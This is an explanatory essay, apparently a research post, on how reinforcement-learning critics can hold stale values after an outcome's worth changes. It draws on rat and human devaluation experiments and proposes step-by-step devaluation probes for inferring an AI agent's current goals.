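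Another option is to ignore the critic and watch the agent learn. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that treating the observed person as a learner was enough for good inference in most cases, even when the assumed details of the learning were wrong. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero, the observer can learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee accurate estimates of the rewards. In the example, the observer would see the agent go left four times and then right, which is good evidence that right is now better but little evidence of how much better.

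### Why the critic has not caught up

In the example, the critic was able to learn, but the agent had not visited the right states. This is less clear-cut in deep reinforcement learning, because one network stores all the values and an update at A2 can also make the value at A1 more or less accurate. Many methods also compute their updates from a target network, a copy of the critic that changes slowly. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes this as a way to reduce swings in the estimates. It also means that the estimates take longer to reflect a change. Agents that train on stored experience may keep learning from episodes recorded before the change.

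The critic may instead be frozen, like the saved copy of the Crafter network, so that visits don't change its values. In the example, A2 would have stayed at 4 however often the agent reached X, and an agent looking two steps ahead would have gone left. Only an agent that plans all the way to X, with a model that includes the new reward, would go right.

A third cause is a change in the agent's needs or instructions that isn't reflected in the critic's inputs. Suppose X is water, worth 4 when the agent is thirsty and 1 when it has just drunk, and the critic's only input is the agent's position. If the agent is thirsty half the time, the value of A2 settles at around 2.5, which is wrong in both conditions. More training won't help, because the same input has two correct values. The same applies if an owner sometimes asks for X and sometimes for Y but the critic doesn't receive the request.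 The Crafter critic avoided this problem with thirst because the drink level was one of its inputs.

The remedy depends on the cause. More experience can correct the value of a neglected state, but someone has to resume training a frozen critic, and a critic that lacks information about needs or instructions has to receive it as an input. An observer who has only the number 3.6 cannot tell which cause applies.

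### Values that are wrong for other reasons

Suppose A1 had read 4.1 before anything changed, when the correct value was 3.6. This would be ordinary estimation error, because the critic is wrong about the conditions in which it learned. Such errors can be very large. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained agents on simulated movement tasks and added random noise to their observations. In the worst case, with a four-legged runner and heavy noise, the critic's values grew out of control and training did not recover, even though the rewards stayed the same throughout.

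A critic can also generalise badly to new situations. If the agent enters a new corridor that looks like A1 but ends at a wall, the critic may well output a value near 3.6. This value isn't stale, because it was never correct for that corridor.

Checking a critic against held-back data can miss staleness. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) measures a critic's error on experience it did not learn from, which is a good way to detect overfitting. But if that experience dates from before X changed, the stale critic passes, because the old episodes did return 3.6 from A1. On new episodes that follow the same path, it is wrong by 2.7. If a critic passes on old episodes but fails on new ones in the same states, that is good evidence of staleness, because a critic with a large estimation error would fail on both.

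Whether a wrong value is outdated or a failure to generalise depends partly on the critic's inputs. If a critic receives the agent's thirst level but was trained only on thirsty agents, a wrong value after drinking is a failure to generalise, and more varied training could fix it.

### Whether deep networks can still revise their values

A critic may be slow to correct an old value even when it receives new experience from every state. Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning, and *AltNet* (2025) defines it as lost when training can no longer improve the network's performance as effectively as that of a freshly initialised network. Losing plasticity makes a stale value last longer, though it doesn't make the value stale in the first place. As a rough comparison, when α is reduced from 0.5 to 0.1 in the example, the agent takes 23 passes to switch instead of 4.

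There is some reason to expect a critic to lose plasticity, the ability to learn from new data, after a devaluation. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) found that this loss occurs most reliably when the correct outputs change and the network has to overwrite its earlier predictions. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that abrupt changes do much more damage than gradual ones. A sudden drop in reward from 4 to 1 is an abrupt change that requires overwriting. *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) restored plasticity to the actor and the critic separately, in agents that learn from images, and concluded that the critic's loss of plasticity was the main obstacle to training.

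Bordne and Biedenkapp measured the critic's plasticity during a million steps of training. At intervals they gave it new targets, which differed from its current outputs by random amounts, and trained it on them for a fixed number of steps. Plasticity is the share of the error that this training removes:

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

In the two harder tasks with heavy noise, plasticity fell most sharply very early in training, so the length of training does not fully explain the loss. On the easiest task, plasticity was higher with noise. When the networks were reset every 200,000 steps, they eventually lost almost no plasticity between resets. The experiment measured the ability to fit arbitrary new targets and did not test whether a critic would learn that an outcome had lost its value.

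The most severe result appears in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which cites a 2024 finding that standard deep networks lose all plasticity within a few million updates when they learn one task after another. Agents cope better with a single change of reward, which is a milder test. In *Reward Inflation* (2026), a simulated runner spent a million steps learning to run forwards and then had to run backwards. Standard agents learned the reversed goal. Agents trained with the paper's method, which reduces the number of inactive units in the network, recovered faster at first, but the two groups later performed about equally well. The early advantage is not firmly established, because it rests on eight runs per group and a p-value of 0.044.

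*Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on one task for 250,000 steps, then on another for 50,000. A design with a slow-changing part and a fast-changing part adapted rapidly to the second task, while a standard value-learning method adapted slowly. The standard method had also been slow to learn the first task, so its slowness on the second does not show that training had damaged it. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) found that renewing the least useful units of a standard actor-critic agent generally did not improve performance on simulated movement tasks. It suggests that the agent's main problem there was keeping what it had learned.

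On this evidence, a long-trained critic can usually revise its values after one change, though it may take much longer than a new critic would. Resets can speed this up, and they erase both stale and useful values. But agents usually keep their stored experience through a reset, and if most of that experience predates the change, the critic will first relearn the old values.

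## Value signals and behaviour in animals after an outcome changes

An observer can read a value estimate directly from a trained network's critic. In an animal, the closest measurement is the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain. Several teams have recorded this release after changing how much an outcome was worth to the animal. Their results give some idea of how well a value signal keeps up with changes in behaviour.

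### Dopamine as a stand-in for a critic

Neuroscientists usually interpret short bursts of dopamine as prediction errors, which are changes in value rather than values. For a cue that arrives without warning, the two are nearly the same. Suppose a rat waits in a box, a tone sounds at an unpredictable moment, and a food pellet follows. The tone brings no reward of its own, so the prediction error when it starts is

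γV(tone) − V(waiting)

If the value of waiting is low and steady, the burst at the tone rises and falls with the tone's value. When the pellet arrives, the error is the pellet's value minus the value predicted from the tone. A fully expected pellet should therefore produce almost no burst.

Suppose the pellet is worth 1 to a hungry rat and 0.2 to a full one, waiting is worth 0, and discounting is negligible. The table gives the prediction error the first time each event happens after the meal.

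| Event | Hungry rat | Full rat, stored value | Full rat, recomputed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Pellet after the tone | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| Pellet without a tone | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The first row is the most useful for judging whether a value is stale, as long as the experimenter takes the reading before the rat gets another pellet after the tone.

Dopamine is only a rough substitute for a critic's output. The burst depends on the difference between the value of the tone and the value of the waiting period, so it would not reveal a change that affected both equally. Dopamine may also energise movement, so part of a burst may reflect readiness to act. Dopamine signals also vary between parts of the accumbens. It seems reasonable to use cue-evoked dopamine as evidence that a value has gone up or down, but not as a measure of how much the animal wants something.

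### Cue signals after a large meal

In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) recorded dopamine in eight rats that could press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. Some trials offered only one reward and others offered a choice. Before two of the four sessions, the rats had an hour of free access to one reward, eating an average of 11.5 grams of pellets or drinking an average of about 25 millilitres of solution. They then favoured the other reward on choice trials, although as a group they had shown no preference when hungry.

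Dopamine changed in the same direction. After the rats had filled up on sugar solution, the cue for pellets triggered more dopamine release than the cue for sugar, and after they had filled up on pellets, the order reversed. The difference was already present in the first 24 trials, a fifth of the session. But the rats were receiving both rewards during those trials, so they could have learned the new values from experience.

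The first presentation of each cue is a better test. Dopamine was lower than in the hungry session, but it fell about as much for the reward the rats still wanted as for the one they had just filled up on. A few seconds later, after the lever had come out but before any reward had arrived, dopamine was lower for the devalued option than for the other. Papageorgiou and colleagues conclude that part of the signal can update without new experience of the reward, but that the cue's value updates fully only with such experience.

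When the rats returned hungry for the next session, the first cue for the previously devalued reward triggered as much dopamine release as it had originally. If the brain stored a single value for each cue, that value would have had to rise again through new pairings of cue and reward. The rats may instead have kept separate values for being hungry and being full, much as the Crafter critic learned different values of water for different drink levels.

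The size of a rat's dopamine response to the cue did not reliably predict how strongly that rat favoured the valued reward (r = 0.18). A group of eight is too small to rule out a moderate relationship, but the experiment does not support ranking individual animals' desires by their dopamine responses.

Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, ran a cleaner test of the first response. They taught 20 rats that a five-second tone predicted a pellet, then compared 14 rats' responses to the tone alone before and after a 30-minute break. During the break, the rats got pellets, their ordinary chow or nothing, depending on the day. They then heard the tone three times without a pellet. On pellet days, the rats had eaten pellets while becoming full but had not heard the tone followed by a pellet since the meal.

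After either meal, the tone triggered less dopamine release than it did after a break with no food. The drop was present on the first tone after the pellet meal, but became clear only on the second tone after chow. If the tone had a stored value that only new pairings could correct, that value should not have fallen this fast.

Unannounced pellets triggered about as much dopamine release after a meal as before it, whereas both accounts in the table predict that the response to the pellet drops from 1 to 0.2. An earlier experiment from the same laboratory had found a drop. Robke and colleagues suggest the timing of the meal may explain the difference, because in the earlier work the rats ate before the session began and the first pellets may have signalled what the whole session was worth.

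Once the tone and pellet were paired again, the dopamine response to the tone returned to its earlier level within two pairings, although the rats had just eaten a large meal. In a separate group of eight rats, the same two kinds of meal reduced lever pressing for pellets, even though those rats were still earning pellets during the test. If the rats in the dopamine experiment were similarly less willing to work for pellets, their restored dopamine response overstated the pellets' current value. This evidence is suggestive at best because it compares different animals doing different tasks.

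A meal of chow lowered the dopamine response to the tone nearly as much as a meal of pellets did, which makes the signal harder to interpret. If a rat predicted a pellet and consulted its current appetite for pellets, eating pellets should have lowered the response more. The drop could reflect a general loss of hunger. An observer could not tell from the lower signal alone which food had lost its appeal.

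People show a similar mixture of responses after devaluation. Pool, Pauli and colleagues (2023), in *Neural substrates of parallel devaluation-sensitive and devaluation-insensitive Pavlovian learning in humans*, taught 29 people that certain images predicted a sweet or salty snack on the left or right of a screen. The participants then ate one of the snacks until it became less pleasant. During the test, black patches hid the snack videos so that participants could not relearn the values. Their pupil responses to images predicting the devalued snack shrank, but there was no clear change in how long they looked towards the side where they expected it. In brain scans, activity in an area including the ventral striatum had followed reward prediction errors during learning, and it was sensitive to the devaluation. The statistical support for this last result is modest, and brain scans do not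 measure dopamine directly. Still, the experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a signal resembling a prediction error must come from stored values alone.

### A taste that has become unpleasant

Illness can reverse an outcome's value without changing hunger. Loh, Hurh and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine activity encodes the changing valence of the same stimulus*, infused sugar solution directly into rats' mouths, so they could not avoid tasting it. Straight after the session, some rats received an injection of lithium chloride, which causes malaise. Others received it a day later, too late for them to connect the malaise with the sugar. All the rats tasted the sugar again three days after the first session.

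Dopamine release in response to the sugar fell in the 11 rats that had become ill straight after tasting it and stayed the same in the 10 that had become ill later. Recordings from dopamine-producing cells in another 13 rats gave the same result. The rats with the aversion also moved their noses and forepaws more during the infusions, as rats do when they taste something bitter.

The team gave another 15 rats sugar without illness on five days and offered them a choice of sugar or water after each session. On the first day, the rats with the aversion had a weak dopamine response and avoided the sugar. Their dopamine response was no longer significantly below its original level on the second day, and their preference for sugar recovered on the third. Across the experiment, the dopamine response accounted for about 38% of the variation in preference. After three pairings of sugar and illness,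 both measures took longer to recover, and that share rose to 59%.

The recovery depended on tasting the sugar again. In another group, the response was still low after a week without tasting it. This fits a stored value that experience has to correct, although here the taste slowly became acceptable again, the reverse of a devaluation.

Loh and colleagues found much closer agreement between dopamine and preference than Papageorgiou and colleagues did, but Loh's group measured the response to the outcome itself, when the sugar was already in the rat's mouth. This is like reading the value closest to the altered outcome in the earlier example with X and Y, which is updated first. The result does not show whether a tone or lever that had predicted sugar would have lost its value at the same time.

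### A lever that had signalled only unpleasant salt

The experiments so far mostly concern outcomes that lost value. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, studied an outcome that gained value. Their 12 rats had never experienced serious salt deficiency. From time to time a metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a device then put a 9% salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, into the rat's mouth. The salt arrived whatever the rat did, so the lever was only a signal. A second lever on the opposite wall signalled sugar solution, and a third signalled nothing.

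The rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever but soon learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with two drugs that imitate the bodily signals of sodium deficiency. The next day the salt lever came out again, without salt.

When the salt lever first appeared after the rats received the drugs, they went to it within seconds, sniffed it and nibbled it, although they had not yet tasted strong salt in their new condition. The sugar lever was about as attractive as before, and the rats still ignored the third lever, so the drugs had not made every lever more interesting. In more than 80% of the rats, the salt lever also brought on the tongue movements and paw licking that normally accompany a pleasant taste.

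The experimenters delivered the salt only after this test. The rats reacted to it mostly with signs of pleasure, but these new pairings did not make the lever any more attractive than it had already become. Five days later, with their sodium restored, the rats were again wary of the lever, though less than at first. They had not tasted the 9% solution while they recovered, but they had been free to drink a weaker salt solution, so the return to avoidance is a less strict test than the original change.

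A purely stored value would have predicted continued avoidance. Suppose the salt was worth −1 during training, so that the lever's value settled at −0.9 with a γ of 0.9. Sodium deficiency raises the worth of salt to 1, but it does not give the rat a new pairing of lever and salt, so the lever is still at −0.9 when it next appears. With a learning rate of 0.5, temporal-difference learning would then need four pairings to make the lever's value positive:

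| New pairings completed | Value of lever | Value of salt taste |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.90 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

Scaling up the lever's stored value as the rat's need grows would not explain the switch, because that value is negative and would stay negative. The brain must have combined something it remembered about the lever with its present need for sodium. Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats remembered the sensation of saltiness as well as its unpleasantness, and that the sodium-deficient brain gave this sensation a new value when the lever appeared. They also describe a computational model that reproduces the switch. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the psychologist Frederick Toates had already suggested in the 1980s the general idea that a cue's power to motivate depends on the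 animal's bodily state when it meets the cue.

An observer who relied on the stored −0.9 would have badly understated the lever's attraction. It is less clear whether the observer would also have understated a goal. The rats were gnawing at an object that had never produced salt, so their approach doesn't show that they would choose an action because it led to salt. Later that night they drank about 21 millilitres of salt solution, compared with their usual intake of under 3, but by then they had tasted salt while deficient.

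The experiment also did not record dopamine at the lever. In separate rats, the researchers measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active cells, and found large increases in the accumbens and connected regions when sodium deficiency and the salt lever occurred together. Those regions may have contributed to the change, but Fos does not measure a value. Other researchers have recorded dopamine responses to salt itself. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, tasting salt lowered dopamine cell activity below baseline under normal conditions but caused large peaks after sodium depletion. Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, found that as deficient rats satisfied their need, the dopamine response dropped sharply, just before their behaviour changed. As with the sugar aversion, these are responses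 to a taste in the mouth, so they don't show whether dopamine at the lever would have switched before the rats tasted the salt again, as their behaviour did.

### Incentive learning

Other rats have failed to make an adjustment that looks easier. The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. They then made the rats thirsty and let them use the lever and chain, which no longer delivered anything. A rat that understood its situation should have preferred the lever, since sugar water would relieve its thirst, but the rats used both about equally.

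A second set of rats received sugar water and pellets before they encountered the lever and chain. The rats that were hungry during these sessions later behaved like the first rats. Those that were thirsty during them pressed the lever much more than they pulled the chain when they were thirsty again, because they had already drunk sugar water while thirsty. Psychologists call this incentive learning, in which an animal learns through experience how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state.

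The result complicates the distinction between model-based and model-free choice. The pretrained rats could combine what they knew about the lever with what they knew about sugar water, as a model-based agent does. The other rats had learned the same connection between lever and sugar water but apparently lacked an up-to-date value for the drink. In the three-part world model described by Daw and colleagues, their transitions and outcomes were correct but one outcome's utility was outdated.

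If an experimenter changes an outcome's value in a devaluation test without letting the animal experience the outcome again, the animal may keep pressing the lever because it hasn't learned the new value, not out of habit. The rats in Adams and Dickinson's 1981 experiment, by contrast, had encountered the food again after it first made them ill.

Two actions by the same rat can suggest opposite conclusions about how much it wants food. In an early study, Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach their food. When he tested them when they were full, with no food available, they pressed the lever frequently but seldom went through the flap. Rats that had trained while full and were then tested hungry pressed slowly but often went through the flap. Pressing depended on incentive learning, while the flap response changed immediately with hunger. An observer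 who counted only presses would have overestimated the first group's desire for food and underestimated the second's.

### Byrnes's explanation

Unlike the thirsty rats, the salt rats seemed to know that something would be good in a condition they had never been in. Byrnes (2024), in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, explains the difference with two kinds of learned prediction in the brain. The first is a general estimate of valence, which he identifies with a critic. The second consists of narrow forecasts of bodily events, such as an imminent taste of salt. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive these forecasts, compare them with the state of the body and produce valence of their own.

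A change in bodily state can then alter behaviour in two ways. The critic can take the bodily state as an input and learn from experience that, for example, sugar water is good when the animal is thirsty. Or the forecast can stay the same while the innate circuits respond to it differently. Byrnes thinks that incentive learning works in the first way and the salt experiment in the second. The lever always produced a forecast of salt. The innate circuits gave that forecast a negative value in a normal rat and a positive one in a salt-deficient rat, so the rat didn't need to learn anything new.

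Byrnes argues that a forecast of drinking did not change the thirsty rats' behaviour in the same way because bodily forecasts fade quickly with delay and intervening steps, while the critic's estimate extends to actions much further from the outcome. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. A rat that pressed the lever for sugar water still had to walk to the dispenser and open a flap. The flap results fit this account well, because opening the flap comes immediately before eating. According to Byrnes, a later study by the same experimenters confirmed that incentive learning matters more for actions further from the outcome.

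Byrnes uses an example from Dickinson's holiday in Sicily. Dickinson ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning he was thirsty and went looking for more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he could see the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. On Byrnes's account, the idea of getting watermelon still had a high stored value while the fruit was far away, and the forecast of nausea appeared only when it was close.

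Byrnes himself raises many of the reasons for caution. The two experiments differed in need and taste as well as delay. He believes that other studies also found incentive learning with salt, which would favour the delay as the explanation, but a direct comparison would be more convincing. The flap might also have smelled of food. If his account is right, a gap of several seconds between the salt lever and the salt should weaken the sudden attraction.

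Prior experience is harder to exclude. The salt rats may once have been slightly short of sodium and eaten slightly salty food at the time. Their critic could then have generalised from that experience, without innate circuits having to reinterpret a forecast. This is plausible because when experimenters repeated the thirst test with more dilute sugar water, the rats adjusted at once. Dickinson and Balleine suggested that the weak solution tasted like plain water, which the rats had often drunk when thirsty. A combination of need and outcome that seems new to the experimenter may therefore be familiar to the rat.

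In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague, rats learned to press a lever and then walk to a drink. Some rats got salt water by pressing and plain water for free, while others got the reverse. When the rats were later deprived of salt, both groups immediately pressed more often, and they pressed equally often. Because the increase did not depend on whether pressing had produced salt, it was not evidence that the rats were pressing to get salt. Byrnes suggests that being in a place where salt used to arrive made the rats generally eager, and the lever was an obvious thing to act on.

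In January 2026 Byrnes added that he had oversimplified how quickly bodily forecasts fade. After gagging on the watermelon, Dickinson would presumably have felt his stomach turn at the thought of it, so at least some forecasts can reach further ahead. A reader had also pointed out that the post mixes up several kinds of delay, including how quickly a prediction is learned and how far ahead it reaches once learned. These corrections don't refute the two routes, but they weaken the claim that delay neatly separates them. Byrnes considers experiments of this kind an indirect way to study the brain, because even someone who accepts his framework can often explain the same result in more than one way.

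### What carries over to AI agents

The animal results are relevant to AI agents mainly because what an observer infers can depend on where they take a reading. The value of a cue and the response to its outcome can change separately, as they did in Robke's rats and in the earlier example of the half-updated critic.

What the agent has experienced since the change also matters. A value may be current even without new experience, because the agent may have another way to take its present needs into account. Planning can also rely on outdated values. If the rewards change but a program's learned model of them does not, a program that plans with that model is in much the same position as the thirsty rats. It may predict the outcome perfectly and still assign it the old value.

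Most of the difficulties of measuring dopamine don't apply to AI agents, because an engineer can read the critic's output directly, test exact copies of the same agent and repeat the reading as often as needed. The particular delays were measured in rats, and Byrnes suspects that bodily forecasts may reach further ahead in monkeys and humans. These experiments also don't show how many steps would matter in a program.

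We should not expect an ordinary critic to show the sudden reversal seen in the salt experiment. A network trained only to predict reward has no innate circuit that makes salt attractive when sodium is low. It may generalise correctly if its inputs include a new need, but there is no special reason to expect this. The brain-like systems that Byrnes has in mind could be different, because their designers would write a reward function to do the job of the innate circuits. One reader of his earlier post, *Inner alignment in salt starved rats*, hoped that a similar mechanism might help people steer such a system towards goals they approve of. That mechanism would also make the critic alone a poor guide to what the system would do next. An observer would need to know which outcomes the system was forecasting and how its reward function would respond to those forecasts under present conditions.

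## Designing a devaluation probe for an AI agent

In a devaluation probe, an observer who finds a high readout for some outcome makes that outcome worthless and watches whether the agent still works for it. The probe bears on goals because an outcome is a current goal only if the agent's choice depends on it. If the agent works as hard as before, either its choice doesn't depend on the outcome's worth or the test has gone wrong. Most of the work in designing a probe is distinguishing between these two explanations.

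### What makes an action goal-directed

Psychologists take their standard criterion for goal-directed action from a 1990 paper by Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson. It requires evidence that an action comes from a belief about what it will bring about and a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a later paper on the theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. An experimenter tests the belief by changing the link between the action and the outcome, and the desire by changing the outcome's worth. An action is goal-directed only if it responds to both changes.

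Devaluation tests only the desire. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, use a pigeon to show why the belief matters too. The pigeon pecked at a small visual signal that had always come before food. The experimenters then arranged for every peck to cancel the food. The pecking died away because the signal no longer led to food. Once the pigeon stopped, the food came back, and the pigeon started pecking again. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. A belief that pecking produced food can't explain this pattern, since the pigeon resumed pecking after getting food by not pecking.

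Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, point out that reflexes of this kind often weaken when the food loses its value. The pigeon could therefore pass a devaluation test even if it was not pecking to get food. To detect this in an AI agent, an observer could swap the outcomes of two actions and let the agent learn of the swap. An agent working for a particular outcome should then change actions.

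The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment tests a belief or desire in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing for devalued food, someone who thinks it presses to get the food can always keep that view by giving up a background assumption, such as that the rat no longer wants the food. Heyes and Dickinson accept this and cite the thirsty rats that had not yet learned the value of sugar water. An experimenter could easily have misjudged those rats' behaviour as not goal-directed.

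They defend the criterion as a practical rule. People attribute goals so readily, even to sunflowers turning towards the light, that researchers need to say what evidence would count against doing so. This seems a fair defence, but the two results of a probe are not equally informative. If an agent stops working for the devalued outcome but keeps working for another, that is fairly good evidence that the devalued outcome's worth mattered. Persistence is harder to interpret because it has many more possible explanations.

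### The protocol step by step

*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on people whose design also suits machines. The 90 participants played two games at once, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost one cent. After 200 trials, the experimenters announced that the container for one colour was full, so more coins of that colour would add nothing to the player's earnings. A goal-directed player should then stop paying for chances to win them.

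An equivalent probe for an AI agent needs two outcomes, X and Y, of which the observer devalues only X.

1. Record the critic's estimates for both outcomes on a fixed set of inputs. The set should include situations close to each outcome and situations several steps away, because the critic may update them at different times.
2. Train or select one action that earns X and another that earns Y, with about the same difficulty and payoff. Any training can change the critic, so repeat the recording afterwards.
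3. Devalue X without letting the agent perform the action. The observer can place the agent directly at X with the reward set to zero, or tell it that X is now worthless.
4. Check that the change has reached the agent. Gillan and colleagues gave people four seconds to collect coins from a display of ten gold and ten silver. An observer can run a similar check on a separate copy of the agent, so that it does not affect the main test.
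5. Let the agent act, but hide the results and switch off learning. Gillan and colleagues gave people four trials with hidden results before the announcement, so that they would not confuse the missing feedback with the devaluation. Twenty test trials followed, ten for each colour.
6. Compare the agent's work for X with its work for Y.
7. Record the readout again on the original inputs, before the agent receives any feedback.

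The comparison in step 6 is a subtraction:

sensitivity = (fall in work for X) − (fall in work for Y)

Suppose the agent made 50 attempts at each outcome before X was devalued, and afterwards made 20 at X and 40 at Y. Attempts fell by 30 for X and 10 for Y, so the sensitivity is the difference, 20. An observer who looked only at X would attribute the full fall of 30 to the devaluation, even though attempts at Y, which kept its value, also fell by 10. The same subtraction applies to the readouts. In other copies of the agent, the observer should devalue Y instead of X, in case the agent finds one of the actions easier to give up.

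### A proposed experiment with identical copies

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment of this kind but reports no results from it. The proposal concerns compulsion. In an earlier experiment, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for outcomes they knew to be worthless more often than healthy people did, and they knew less about which response earned which outcome. One explanation is that their goal-directed control is weak, and another is that repetition has made their habits too strong.

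In the proposed experiment, an agent learns from rewards to give particular responses to particular cues. One copy trains briefly, and an identical copy trains for a long time. The experimenters then make one outcome worthless, either by silently cutting its reward to zero between training and test or by announcing the change to the agent. They test both copies without feedback and also check whether each can identify which outcome each response earns.

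If only the long-trained copy persists, and it still knows what its responses earn, that is evidence for strong habits. If both copies persist about equally and know little about what their responses earn, that is evidence for weak goal-directed control. Schulz and Scheuber don't think this behaviour would be conclusive, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. They put more weight on silencing the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. This should restore sensitivity to devaluation if strong habits are the cause, but not if goal-directed control is weak. Engineers can only do this if they can tell the agent's habitual parts from its goal-directed ones, which may rule out many language models.

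The test of outcome knowledge is probably the most useful part of the design for someone checking a critic. An agent that no longer knows what its action leads to cannot use the information that X is worthless, even if it fully understands it.

Schulz and Scheuber also describe a control for agents built on language models, which they call a told copy. This copy gets no training, but is given a written description of the training history and then takes the same test. If it also persists, the experimenters cannot distinguish the effect of training from the effect of reading about it. The text that language models learn from describes habits, so a model might act habitually simply because the description suggests it. If the told copy does not persist, training has produced something that the description did not. That conclusion is safe only if the copy can use a similar description on a separate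 task, which a small model may be unable to do. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 published studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had used a told copy.

A change in a language model can last in its weights, the numbers set by its training, or exist only while some text is in front of the model. If an observer tells a language-model agent that X is worthless and then records the second readout in a new conversation, the announcement is no longer in front of the model and can't have affected the readout. The observer should take one reading with the announcement present, to see whether it affects the critic's values, and another without it, to see whether anything has changed permanently.

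Long training may itself cause damage unrelated to the outcome, such as a loss of plasticity. Schulz and Scheuber suggest a control trained for the same number of steps on neutral data.

### The four possible results

In this table, "fell" means that the measure fell more for X than for Y.

| Readout for X | Work for X | Most direct reading | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | Fell | The critic and the agent's choices both reflect the new worth of X | The agent learned from feedback during the test; it was responding to a cue, like the pigeon; it recognised the test |
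| Unchanged | Fell | The stored value is stale and overstates the goal | The readout measured something other than X; the agent stopped because it recognised the test |
| Fell | Unchanged | The agent's choices no longer depend on the worth of X | The action also serves another end; the agent had too little time to deliberate; it has forgotten that the action leads to X |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The agent still pursues X, as the readout indicates | The agent never learned of the change; its critic and its choices are both out of date; X still has some worth to it |

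The last row is the easiest to misread because the readout and the behaviour agree. In the earlier example where the reward for X fell from 4 to 1, the agent without a model kept going left because of the same outdated value that appeared in the readout.

The observer can also take a reading next to X. In that example, the value there had already fallen to 1, so the reading would have shown the change. Another option is to follow the test with a second one that includes feedback. Balleine and Dezfouli report that even heavily trained animals quickly stop performing an action that delivers a devalued outcome. If feedback soon lowers both the readout and the agent's work for X, both were out of date. If neither changes, X may have kept some worth that the observer overlooked.

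If the readout falls after the devaluation but the behaviour doesn't change, the agent may still want X, perhaps because it has found another use for it, and the readout then understates the goal. Alternatively, an actor that hasn't been retrained since the devaluation may be repeating its old action, in which case X is not a current goal. Swapping the results of the two actions would help to distinguish these cases, since an agent that still wants X should switch to the action that now produces it.

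An unchanged result is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a small or noisy experiment will miss many real differences. Balleine and Dezfouli complain that researchers often call an action habitual because they failed to find a difference between a devalued group and a control group. The observer should decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then run enough copies of the agent to detect it, which is much easier with software than with rats.

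### Agents that have not taken in the change

People who seem to act out of habit have sometimes just misunderstood the experiment. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that this had happened in earlier studies where people pressed keys for snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were full. Many kept pressing for that snack, but they knew they wouldn't have to eat what they earned, and some may have wanted it for later.

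The team replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars that were worth money. After one or three days of training, players saw a message that one of the two would now reduce their earnings. Most of the 107 people in the analysis pressed the key for that reward less, and the length of training made no difference. Those who kept pressing it were more likely to have misunderstood the message, as shown by how pleasant they rated each reward afterwards. The team also reanalysed data from two of the snack studies and found that whether people kept pressing again depended on how well the devaluation had worked.

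Both snack studies checked their devaluation, and on average people liked the snack less after eating it. But the average can drop even if some people's liking barely changes, and those people may account for most of the apparent habits. The check in step 4 should therefore cover every separately trained agent, since two training runs can produce agents that respond differently to the same announcement.

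An agent may also understand that X has been devalued but be unable to act on it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. Its grid tests include layout changes that keep the task equally difficult. An observer could use similar changes before the devaluation to confirm that the agent can reach Y when it has reason to. Without this check, the observer can't rule out that an agent that keeps heading for X is just bad at finding its way anywhere else.

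### A general loss of activity

Devaluation can make an agent less active overall, just as a rat slows down after a large meal. A language-model agent might slow down on everything after reading that part of its task is now pointless. Comparing X with Y detects this. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (Rafei, Suddell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how misleading the uncorrected figures can be.

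Over six days, 29 people played a game in which they learned which of two responses to make to pictures of four buildings. A correct response earned points and a picture of either people or nature. The experimenters then told them that the character in the game had grown bored of one kind of picture, so they should stop responding to the buildings that led to it. A series of tones set when they had to answer, between 0.2 and 1.4 seconds after a building appeared.

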